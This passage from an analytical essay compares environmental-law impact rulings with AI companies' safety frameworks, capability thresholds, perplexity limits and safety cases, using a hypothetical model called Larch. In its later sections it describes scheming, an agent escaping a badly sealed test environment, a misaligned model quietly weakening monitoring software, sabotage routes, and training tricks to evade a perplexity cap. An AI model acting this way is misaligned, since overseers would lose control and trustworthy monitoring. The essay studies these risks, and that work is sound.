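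Lord Sales, who dissented with Lord Richards, thought that emissions from burning fuel were a matter for national governments. Local councils often make the decisions that legally require these assessments, and he thought it would be wrong for a council to decide a planning application on its own opinion of climate policy. He also thought the natural meaning of "effects of the project" excluded what customers later do with its product. The majority answered that national policy may be a good reason to approve a well, but whoever approves it must first know the consequences.

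### Separate project or inevitable result?

The two courts were interpreting different statutes, and the American regulator was deciding about a railway, while the British council was deciding about the wells. A coal mine in Montana is a closer comparison to Horse Hill. When the US Department of the Interior approved an expansion of the Bull Mountains mine in June 2025, it cited *Seven County*. Kranz and Perls report that the department said it didn't have to analyse the burning of the coal because it had no control over that. Coal from such a mine is meant to be burned, so the reasoning in *Finch* would almost certainly have required the analysis.

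This choice can determine whether an assessment covers most of a project's emissions. Paterson's main example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada's tar sands to the United States. Burning the fuel accounted for roughly 61% to 79% of the oil's total emissions, from extraction to final use. Officials spent years studying those emissions, and Paterson argues that under *Seven County* they could have left them out.

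The officials also studied whether the pipeline would increase oil production or whether the same oil would travel by rail instead. This matters for AI too, because cancelling a project that would lead to harm might not prevent the harm, as when a fraudster without access to Larch uses another model.

Neither court was considering software, so their tests apply to Larch only by analogy, and a judge might well sort some of these harms differently. The American test excludes harms that come from someone else's separate project, while the British test clearly covers any harm that is inevitable and can be estimated.

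| | Harm | Someone else's separate project? | Inevitable and possible to estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | No, so it counts | No |
| 2 | Someone steals the weights | Arguable: the thief acts, but the developer guards the weights | No |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | Yes, so it drops out | No |
| 4 | A user commits fraud | Yes, so it drops out | Some fraud is almost certain, but nobody knows how much |
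| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | No, if the chats take place on the developer's own service | Some harm is likely, and estimates are rough |
| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | Yes, so it drops out | No |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | Yes, so it drops out | Economists disagree |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | Arguable: a power company may generate the electricity | Yes, so it counts |

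The biological weapon is the most severe harm on the list, but it does badly on both tests. *Finch* doesn't strictly exclude it, because the majority found that certainty was enough to include an effect in the assessment and didn't say that it was necessary. But the regulations in that case cover "likely" significant effects, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe isn't likely. An assessor who cares about such a chance needs a rule based on both severity and probability.

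Whether fraud is inevitable depends on how we describe the harm. No particular scam is inevitable, but if millions of people use Larch, some of them will surely use it to cheat others. The British judges didn't need to know whose car would burn the Horse Hill oil, so perhaps it shouldn't matter which user commits the fraud. Fraud is harder to estimate, though, because there was an established method for calculating emissions from oil and there is nothing comparable for scams.

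Job losses would fit better under the old American rules on cumulative effects. Larch and its competitors together may eliminate many jobs in an occupation, even if Larch alone eliminates very few. If every developer assesses only its own model, each can truthfully report a small effect.

Under the American test, the Board didn't have to assess the effects of drilling and refining, partly because it had no power over either and the railway couldn't refuse to carry oil. Larch's developer has much more control. It can filter the training data, block dangerous requests, close a fraudster's account and refuse to supply the bank. It could therefore act on information about most of the eight harms, so Justice Sotomayor's approach might require it to consider many that Justice Kavanaugh's leaves out. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses most of this control, but it still has that control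 when it decides whether to publish.

### Where the analogy fails

The majority in *Finch* relied heavily on the fact that oil has few uses. A general-purpose model is more like steel, so someone who wanted a narrow boundary for AI could cite *Finch*. But steel isn't a perfect comparison either. A steelmaker can't learn anything about the emissions of future aircraft by testing a steel bar, whereas Larch's developer can test whether the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen without knowing who will ask for it.

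The other big difference is that environmental assessments are part of the permit process. The company at Horse Hill needed the council's approval before it could begin, which gave the council a reason to demand the assessment, the public a chance to comment, and Sarah Finch a decision to challenge. AI developers usually don't need permission to train or release a model. Without a permit requirement, an assessment can come too late to change anything, or may not happen at all.

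The justices in *Seven County* were comfortable leaving drilling and refining out of the railway's assessment partly because other authorities would have to approve those activities. Kranz and Perls doubt that relying on those approvals works even for oil, since most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time, and nobody adds up the combined effects. For AI, it works for only some harms. A regulator may well examine the bank's loan application, but fraudsters and people trying to make biological weapons don't seek approval.

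## Which harms trigger action under the AI companies' own safety frameworks?

If anyone checks in advance whether Larch would help someone make a pathogen, it will probably be Larch's developer. The leading AI companies have written policies for this kind of check. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. Laws in the EU and California now refer to these policies.

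### From a catastrophe to a safeguard

A company writing one of these policies first picks a few catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out how a model might contribute to each. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards, and tests its models against that threshold at set times. In the original design, a company whose model crossed the threshold had to put the safeguards in place before going any further.

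Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. To apply this to Larch, testers might switch off its filters and try hard to get the most useful advice from it. If the advice was good enough, the developer would need filters that hold up when users try to trick them, and people who keep looking for ways round them. It would also need to protect the weights against theft, because a thief could run Larch without filters.

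The testers can do their part without knowing who will use Larch. The two environmental rulings would probably both exclude this harm, the American one because a criminal's decision comes between the model and the harm, and the British one because an attack isn't likely. A capability threshold avoids both problems because it depends on how severe the harm would be and what the model could contribute, whoever the later user is. The developer also doesn't have to estimate how many science graduates want to kill thousands of people. But because the company never has to arrive at a probability, nobody can compare the remaining risk with a standard such as aviation's one in a billion.

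Harms must be very severe to trigger action. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has a separate threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses it if it could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists and the weapon could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse. The February 2026 version of the policy, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Within five months, a change of wording extended the threshold to weapons that could only match the pandemic's damage.

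Anthropic's two remaining thresholds depend on more than capability. One concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A model crosses it only if people rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and if it has some ability to pursue goals by itself and to deceive. A model could cross this threshold without changing if the company gave it more responsibility.

The other covers automated research, for now mainly research on AI. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient with it, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would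 fit two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In the first section's terms, such a doubling is an effect, although Anthropic also counts one that it expects but has not yet observed.

### Testing intervals and the 6x buffer

A model can cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic's original policy therefore required tests every three months and a "6x scaling buffer". Roughly, the tests were supposed to give warning early enough for the company to scale up a model's training sixfold without reaching the dangerous level.

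After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, which it said had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and it admitted that nobody there could yet confidently predict how close a model was to a threshold. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and changed the policy to acknowledge this. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

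Anthropic had a good reason to lengthen the interval between tests. A rushed tester may fail to bring out what a model can do, and a false all-clear is worse than a late result. But a longer interval makes a reliable buffer more important, and Anthropic loosened both protections at once when it lengthened the interval and conceded that it couldn't measure the buffer.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for preventing the second harm on our list, theft of the weights. The standard is part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a package of stronger protections that Anthropic first activated for a model that same month. It already didn't require Anthropic to defend against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A footnote in the new version, which Anthropic described as a minor revision, also excluded other sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to defend against,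 although an employee who knows the systems well is an obvious candidate for stealing a model.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like.

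Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the entire industry. It no longer promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do useful safety research.

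This is a serious argument, but any developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic responds by making some of its promises conditional on what its rivals do. For example, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for legislation on risk assessments and the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

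Mowshowitz's main complaint about version 3.0 is that nothing in it blocks a release. The company has to make a strong argument for safety, but it judges the strength of that argument itself. He also points out that the policy no longer covers hacking or radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it has dropped the checkpoints that required new tests when a training run had used enough additional computing power. Those checkpoints could trigger a test before training had finished.

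A designated officer still approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The policy has gained some outside scrutiny since February. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

### Which models a Risk Report covers

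Most of the assessment now goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover every model publicly deployed on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover a model deployed only inside the company if, by publication, Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

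Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds just mentioned. An internal model whose only worrying capability was in biology wouldn't have to appear in either document. This omission makes sense if the danger is misuse by the public, but less sense if it is theft or a malicious employee.

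Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gave outsiders information about an internal model known only as Model 2. Staff used the model heavily for coding and other work, although the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule that applied only at external release would therefore not have covered it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

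Outside checking takes time, though. The research organisation METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this disagreement in November, almost four months after 15 July.

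Safeguards can also miss a group of users. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's biological weapons filters had not run on contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this was the report's most serious disclosure. The company had correctly identified models that needed filters, but had not applied the filters to a large group of people who weren't its ordinary customers.

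According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. On 30 November, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets Anthropic pause in any circumstances, even if no threshold has been reached.

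### How other companies draw the line

OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta a Frontier AI Framework. The table compares the 2025 versions of these policies with Anthropic's current policy.

| | Risks covered | When testing happens | Does internal use count? | What is left out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | For each Risk Report, and when a significantly more capable model is released | Yes, if the model adds significantly to misalignment or automated research risk | Harms short of catastrophe, which other company policies and research address |
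| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Before a frontier model's external release, and after significant changes | Yes, for agents that substantially extend what AI can do | Persuasion, because it didn't meet the criteria for inclusion |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Regularly, with alerts set to go off before a model reaches a threshold | Yes, for large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities | Less severe harms, which Google's general AI policies address |
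| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | During development and before release | Partly, since the most dangerous findings restrict access or stop development | Harms that aren't catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy |

The companies' lists of harms differ more than one would expect if they were based only on severity. Three of the lists include cyberattacks, but Anthropic's does not. Its policy stopped listing hacking among the abilities to investigate in February 2026, and Mowshowitz guesses that its models would have passed every test. Anthropic's system card shows that it still tests for hacking, but the policy sets no threshold for the result. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

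OpenAI and Meta are the most explicit about how they chose which harms to include. Both require a harm to be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it at that scale or cost without advanced AI. Both also require it to be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI also requires the harm to be measurable, and defines a severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

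These criteria remove most of our list before anyone tests Larch. Fraud is very old, and job losses usually build up over years. The result also depends on whether a developer counts the harm from each event or the total, which the criteria don't specify. No single scam costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but all the world's scams over several years might.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, compared the twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four areas. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting practices already in use.

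The researchers call for more than a list of thresholds. They say a company should decide how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then trace step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Without this tracing, which they call risk modelling, a threshold is little more than a guess about where the danger begins. The company should use the risk model to explain why a given safeguard, at a given level of ability, keeps the risk below the accepted limit.

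In the study, risk modelling is part of risk identification, where the median score was 16% and combining the best practices from all the companies would have earned 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet listed. Every company scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk, often because it used words like "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors.

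The scores have three limitations. The study graded written commitments, so a company that does good work without promising to do it would score badly. It also took its criteria from a framework that some of the same researchers had proposed. And it came out before Anthropic's rewrite, so the 34% applies to a policy that has since been replaced. Still, the finding about acceptable risk doesn't depend much on the scoring, since anyone can check the documents for a number.

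### A limit on the training run

METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows how hard it has become to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a much simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He suggested that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text during pre-training.

The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. If it gave probability pᵢ to the fragment that actually came next, the average loss over N fragments is

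L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a guess at a coin toss. OpenAI has measured perplexity on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1.

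Under the proposal, companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed common limits in an essay on 30 November. They wrote that the company had paused training and evaluating its top models in September. The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside verifier.

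This would move the start of assessment much earlier. A developer can measure loss during pre-training, before there is a product, a user or even a model that can hold a conversation. Loss does not indicate particular harms, however. A lower loss suggests that the finished model will be more capable, but does not show whether it will be better at designing pathogens or at writing poetry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss makes a poor limit by itself. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. According to a news report on the reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its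 o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily evade a limit by changing the training in a way that worsens the loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch this, but they might miss subtler changes.

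Kaplan also worries that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic regards as the riskier stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. It would rather track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

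Larsen and colleagues accept most of these problems but still support the proposal, because an imperfect limit would slow progress and the companies could improve it later. A rough estimate of the slowdown comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which found that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity had risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might well not, since companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put all their effort into the later stages. I think the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 rules out using loss alone, but not using it as an early alarm.

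### The smaller harms

Critics object that these frameworks leave out harms that are widespread but individually small. Suppose that Larch helped criminals take £200 from each of five million people. The victims would lose £1 billion in total, but this would not meet any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Nor would a million people becoming a little lonelier, or biased decisions spread across hundreds of banks.

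The companies reply that they deal with such harms elsewhere. Anthropic says catastrophic risks aren't the only ones it considers important, and points to its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts. It wants to keep its scaling policy focused on the dangers it prioritises most. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, leaving that risk to its usage rules and misuse investigations.

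It is reasonable to limit these frameworks to the most severe harms. A policy that treated every harm as a possible reason to stop would either stop everything or soon be ignored, and a company can correct many smaller harms after release, but not an epidemic. A capability threshold commits a company, at least on paper, to act at a level set before anyone knows how much money is at stake. The companies' other documents don't make the same commitment for smaller harms. Anthropic's system card includes tests on self-harm and disordered eating, but its scaling policy doesn't specify a score on those tests that would require the company to act.

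### The eight harms under a capability threshold

Applied to Larch, Anthropic's current policy would sort the eight harms as follows.

| | Harm | Would it trigger action? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | Not by itself, but it counts as evidence about misalignment |
| 2 | Someone steals the weights | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough for a thief to cause a catastrophe with it |
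| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | Yes, and before any user has asked |
| 4 | A user commits fraud | No |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | No |
| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | No |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | No |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | No |

This is nearly the opposite of the result in *Finch*, where emissions counted and a biological weapon probably wouldn't have. Theft of the weights, which the system card didn't mention, counts here, but only because of what the thief might do next. If Larch were good at fraud but not at anything more harmful, its developer would have little reason under the policy to guard the weights.

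To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic has to assess whether the model could replace every research scientist and engineer at the company. The result is more direct evidence about possible job losses in one occupation than most economists could gather, but under its policy Anthropic treats it only as a warning about the speed of AI progress.

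## What does a safety case have to cover?

These policies require a company to act when a model crosses a threshold, but not to show that a model below the threshold is safe enough to use. Engineers in some older industries do have to show that their systems are safe enough, and they do so in a safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance (2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The application and environment set the boundary of the assessment, so evidence that a vehicle is safe on roads doesn't establish that it is safe in deserts.

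The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on using them for advanced AI. Until then, safety had mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a series of accidents led people to question whether such rules made developers think about the safety of the whole system. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence.

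### A cart in a warehouse

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless cart in its warehouse. Its engineers *claim* that the cart won't run anyone over. Their *argument* is that the cart can see a person 3 metres ahead and always stops in less than that. With speed v, reaction delay t and braking rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The cart moves at 2 metres per second and, after a delay of a quarter of a second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.5 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking, so it stops in 1.5 metres. The *evidence* consists of tests of the sensor and brakes. The *assumptions* are that the floor is dry and that nobody steps out from behind a shelf less than 1.5 metres ahead.

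If someone mops the floor, the braking rate falls to 0.5 metres per second squared. The same cart now needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it would hit a person it detected 3 metres away. The engineers' case is still correct for dry floors, but it doesn't cover wet ones. They could extend it by slowing the cart to 1.5 metres per second, so that it stops on a wet floor in about 2.6 metres. Or they could keep the dry-floor assumption and ban the cart from wet areas.

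If they choose the ban, they can use the defence guidance's questions about how the people who need to know about the limit will find out and how anyone will enforce it. A barrier that prevents the banned use is much better than a written instruction, and the out-of-scope entry in a model card is usually just a written instruction.

### When there is no given application

A general-purpose model has no set application, and its environment is anywhere with an internet connection. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can check every possible scenario individually. They partly avoid this problem by describing the environment in terms of access, so the developer doesn't have to list what people will use the model for. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, anyone with a free account can use it over the internet, and an AI assistant reports suspected violations to staff.

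The claim in the sketch is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The companies' policies lack this kind of number. But the claim leaves out fraud, which usually kills nobody, and deaths that happen one at a time.

Even after describing access to the model, the developer still has to account for a very wide range of uses. It can try to show that the model couldn't cause the harm in any setting. Otherwise, it has to limit the safety case to one setting and redo the case when that setting changes.

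*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that its AI systems can't cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting". In a control argument, the developer claims that measures such as monitoring or containment prevent the systems from causing one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the systems could do great harm but claims that they behave well anyway. In a deference argument, the developer relies on credible AI advisers that judge the systems to be safe.

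The inability argument is the only one that doesn't depend on the setting in which the model is used. A control argument holds only where the controls are in place, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy of the weights. Trustworthiness depends on the model's propensities, which can change when someone retrains the model or puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

Like capability thresholds, inability arguments don't depend on who the users will be. But they stop working as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that developers would eventually have to rely on other arguments, and for some harms they now have to. For example, Anthropic could no longer make an inability argument about known chemical and biological weapons for the model in its September 2026 system card.

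Inability arguments also work only for harms that require ability. Larch needs no special skill to make biased loan decisions, and it might make more of them if it were worse at judging credit. Buhl and colleagues note that inability arguments don't deal well with malfunctions. Ziosi and colleagues similarly note that tests of a model's performance may not reveal violations of fundamental rights.

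Fixing a setting avoids these problems but requires more paperwork. The developer has to write down which changes the case already allows for and which changes, such as further training or wider access, require a new one. It can also give the case an expiry date. If open-ended use proves too hard to defend, Buhl and colleagues suggest writing cases for specific applications, although people would get less use out of the model.

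### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it from outside. DeepMind's researchers argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its surroundings. They then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. Writing H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is:

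If H, then S and A.
Not S, or not A.
Therefore, not H.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion holds if both premises are true. Testing can support the second premise. The first limits what the safety case covers, because it assumes that a model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on the draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so they wouldn't adopt one another's doubts. They then drew their own model of the system, mapped routes to harm, looked for counterexamples and wrote counter-cases for the opposite conclusion.

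The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers set their own threshold at a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The tests mainly covered the bare model, one of eleven components in the reviewers' diagram. In real use, the instructions, memory and tools around a model can give it information it couldn't have worked out by itself.

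The main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument, since most of the paper was about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

The reviewers doubted that assumption, and described several routes to severe harm that don't need exceptional stealth:

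- An employee gives an agent too much access. In one of their scenarios, a researcher runs a test in a badly sealed environment and the agent gets out, much as one did in an accident that Anthropic later disclosed.
- Staff hand over more and more of their work to AI until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. This could happen even if the model had no bad intentions.
- A misaligned model helps to write the company's monitoring software and slightly weakens it, and a more capable successor takes advantage. People check so much AI-written code that they might miss a small change even if the model didn't hide it well.

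They also had examples from ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after sending out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. (Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example.)

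A safety case about scheming can reasonably leave out careless engineers, but then DeepMind should have limited its main claim to scheming, as the reviewers recommended. DeepMind could narrow the claim by stating the mechanism and the setting, or keep the broad claim and add arguments about the other routes.

The other recommendations on scope would apply to any developer. The developer should state which decision the safety case supports, whether the case covers the bare model or the model with its tools, which teams will use the model and with what permissions, and what would make the case expire. The developer should also publish its own analysis of routes to harm, including those that begin with human error. Reviewers should map the routes themselves before reading the developer's list, because it is hard to think of what is missing from a list you have just read.

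The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. If it was only a research exercise, some of these gaps matter less. The reviewers also praised its unusually clear structure and thought the gaps were typical of the field.

### A case about one kind of harm

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a narrower and clearer scope. Sabotage here means a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The model might do this in pursuit of a dangerous goal or through an innocent mistake in high-stakes work. Anthropic excluded threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role.

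Anthropic examined eight routes. Six are within the company, such as a model inserting hidden weaknesses into code or poisoning the training data of its successors. The other two are sabotage of research at another AI developer and manipulation of decisions in a major government. Anthropic found no sign that the model had consistent dangerous goals, thought it very unlikely that the model could hide such goals, and relied on monitoring to address much of the remaining risk. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

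Anthropic didn't claim that its eight routes were complete. It made the weaker claim that these routes, together with others that have similar causes and remedies, account for the vast majority of the relevant risk. It also listed circumstances that would cast doubt on whether the case still applied, including:

- A newly retrained model goes into wide use without a fresh check of its alignment.
- A new model works in a setting where one of the eight routes clearly applies, but fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what it is doing.
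- A major government that uses Claude comes to rely so heavily on an AI model that the model could sway high-stakes decisions.
- A new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor.

Like the dry floor in the warehouse, these are assumptions the safety case depends on, and most are specific enough to check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) proposed adding the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with looser safeguards, since sabotage might be easier there than at Anthropic.

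METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist before release, so a safety case that Anthropic finished by then would have been weaker than the one METR reviewed.

The report's conclusion of "very low" risk covered only sabotage and excluded deliberate misuse. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the same report that its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests of computer use, so a reader might think that "very low" applied to chemical weapons too. A developer can fill such gaps by writing several narrow cases and presenting them together. Anthropic moved in this direction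 the same month, when it made sabotage the first threat in its wider Risk Report for February.

### Who chooses the claim?

Whoever writes a safety case usually chooses its main claim, and therefore what it leaves out. A developer can write an excellent case about a harm other than the one it worries about. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and to review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners believe it does.

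The problem is smaller in regulated industries because the regulator typically sets the objectives. A nuclear operator, for example, can't limit its safety case to fires. An AI company that writes a safety case voluntarily chooses the objectives itself and then argues that it has met them.

The best reply to this criticism is that outsiders can at least challenge a written boundary. DeepMind's reviewers could object to the words "internal deployment" because DeepMind had published them. The reviewers would have had much less to examine if the company had only announced that Gemini was safe. Even a narrow safety case lists assumptions, so outsiders can ask what happens if one fails.

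I think the reply is right, but a challenge also has to arrive in time and reach someone who will act on it. DeepMind's case was supposed to hold for immediate successors within four months. The review came out eleven months after the case, too late to affect any decision about the models covered. METR was much quicker because Anthropic cooperated. The company gave METR confidential material, answered more than two dozen questions and sent a revised draft within three weeks of the original. METR (2026) expected the public version to reflect the revisions.

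METR mostly tested the argument within the scope Anthropic had set, though, and mentioned in a footnote that the report didn't aim to cover other harms. This was a sensible way to review that document, but even a thorough outside review can leave the choice of claim unexamined. Somebody other than the developer needs to ask which cases are missing. That is a lot of work, since reviewing one case took about four months of one person's time and Anthropic's August Risk Report ran to 186 pages by Mowshowitz's count.

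### What Larch's developer could argue before release

Under the defence guidance, work on a safety case should begin at the concept stage, with an updated report before major steps such as user trials. Larch's developer could likewise start its case before pre-training. How much the case could cover by the end of training depends on whether the developer knows the setting or can show that the setting doesn't matter.

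| | Harm | Could a case cover it at training time? |
|---|---|---|
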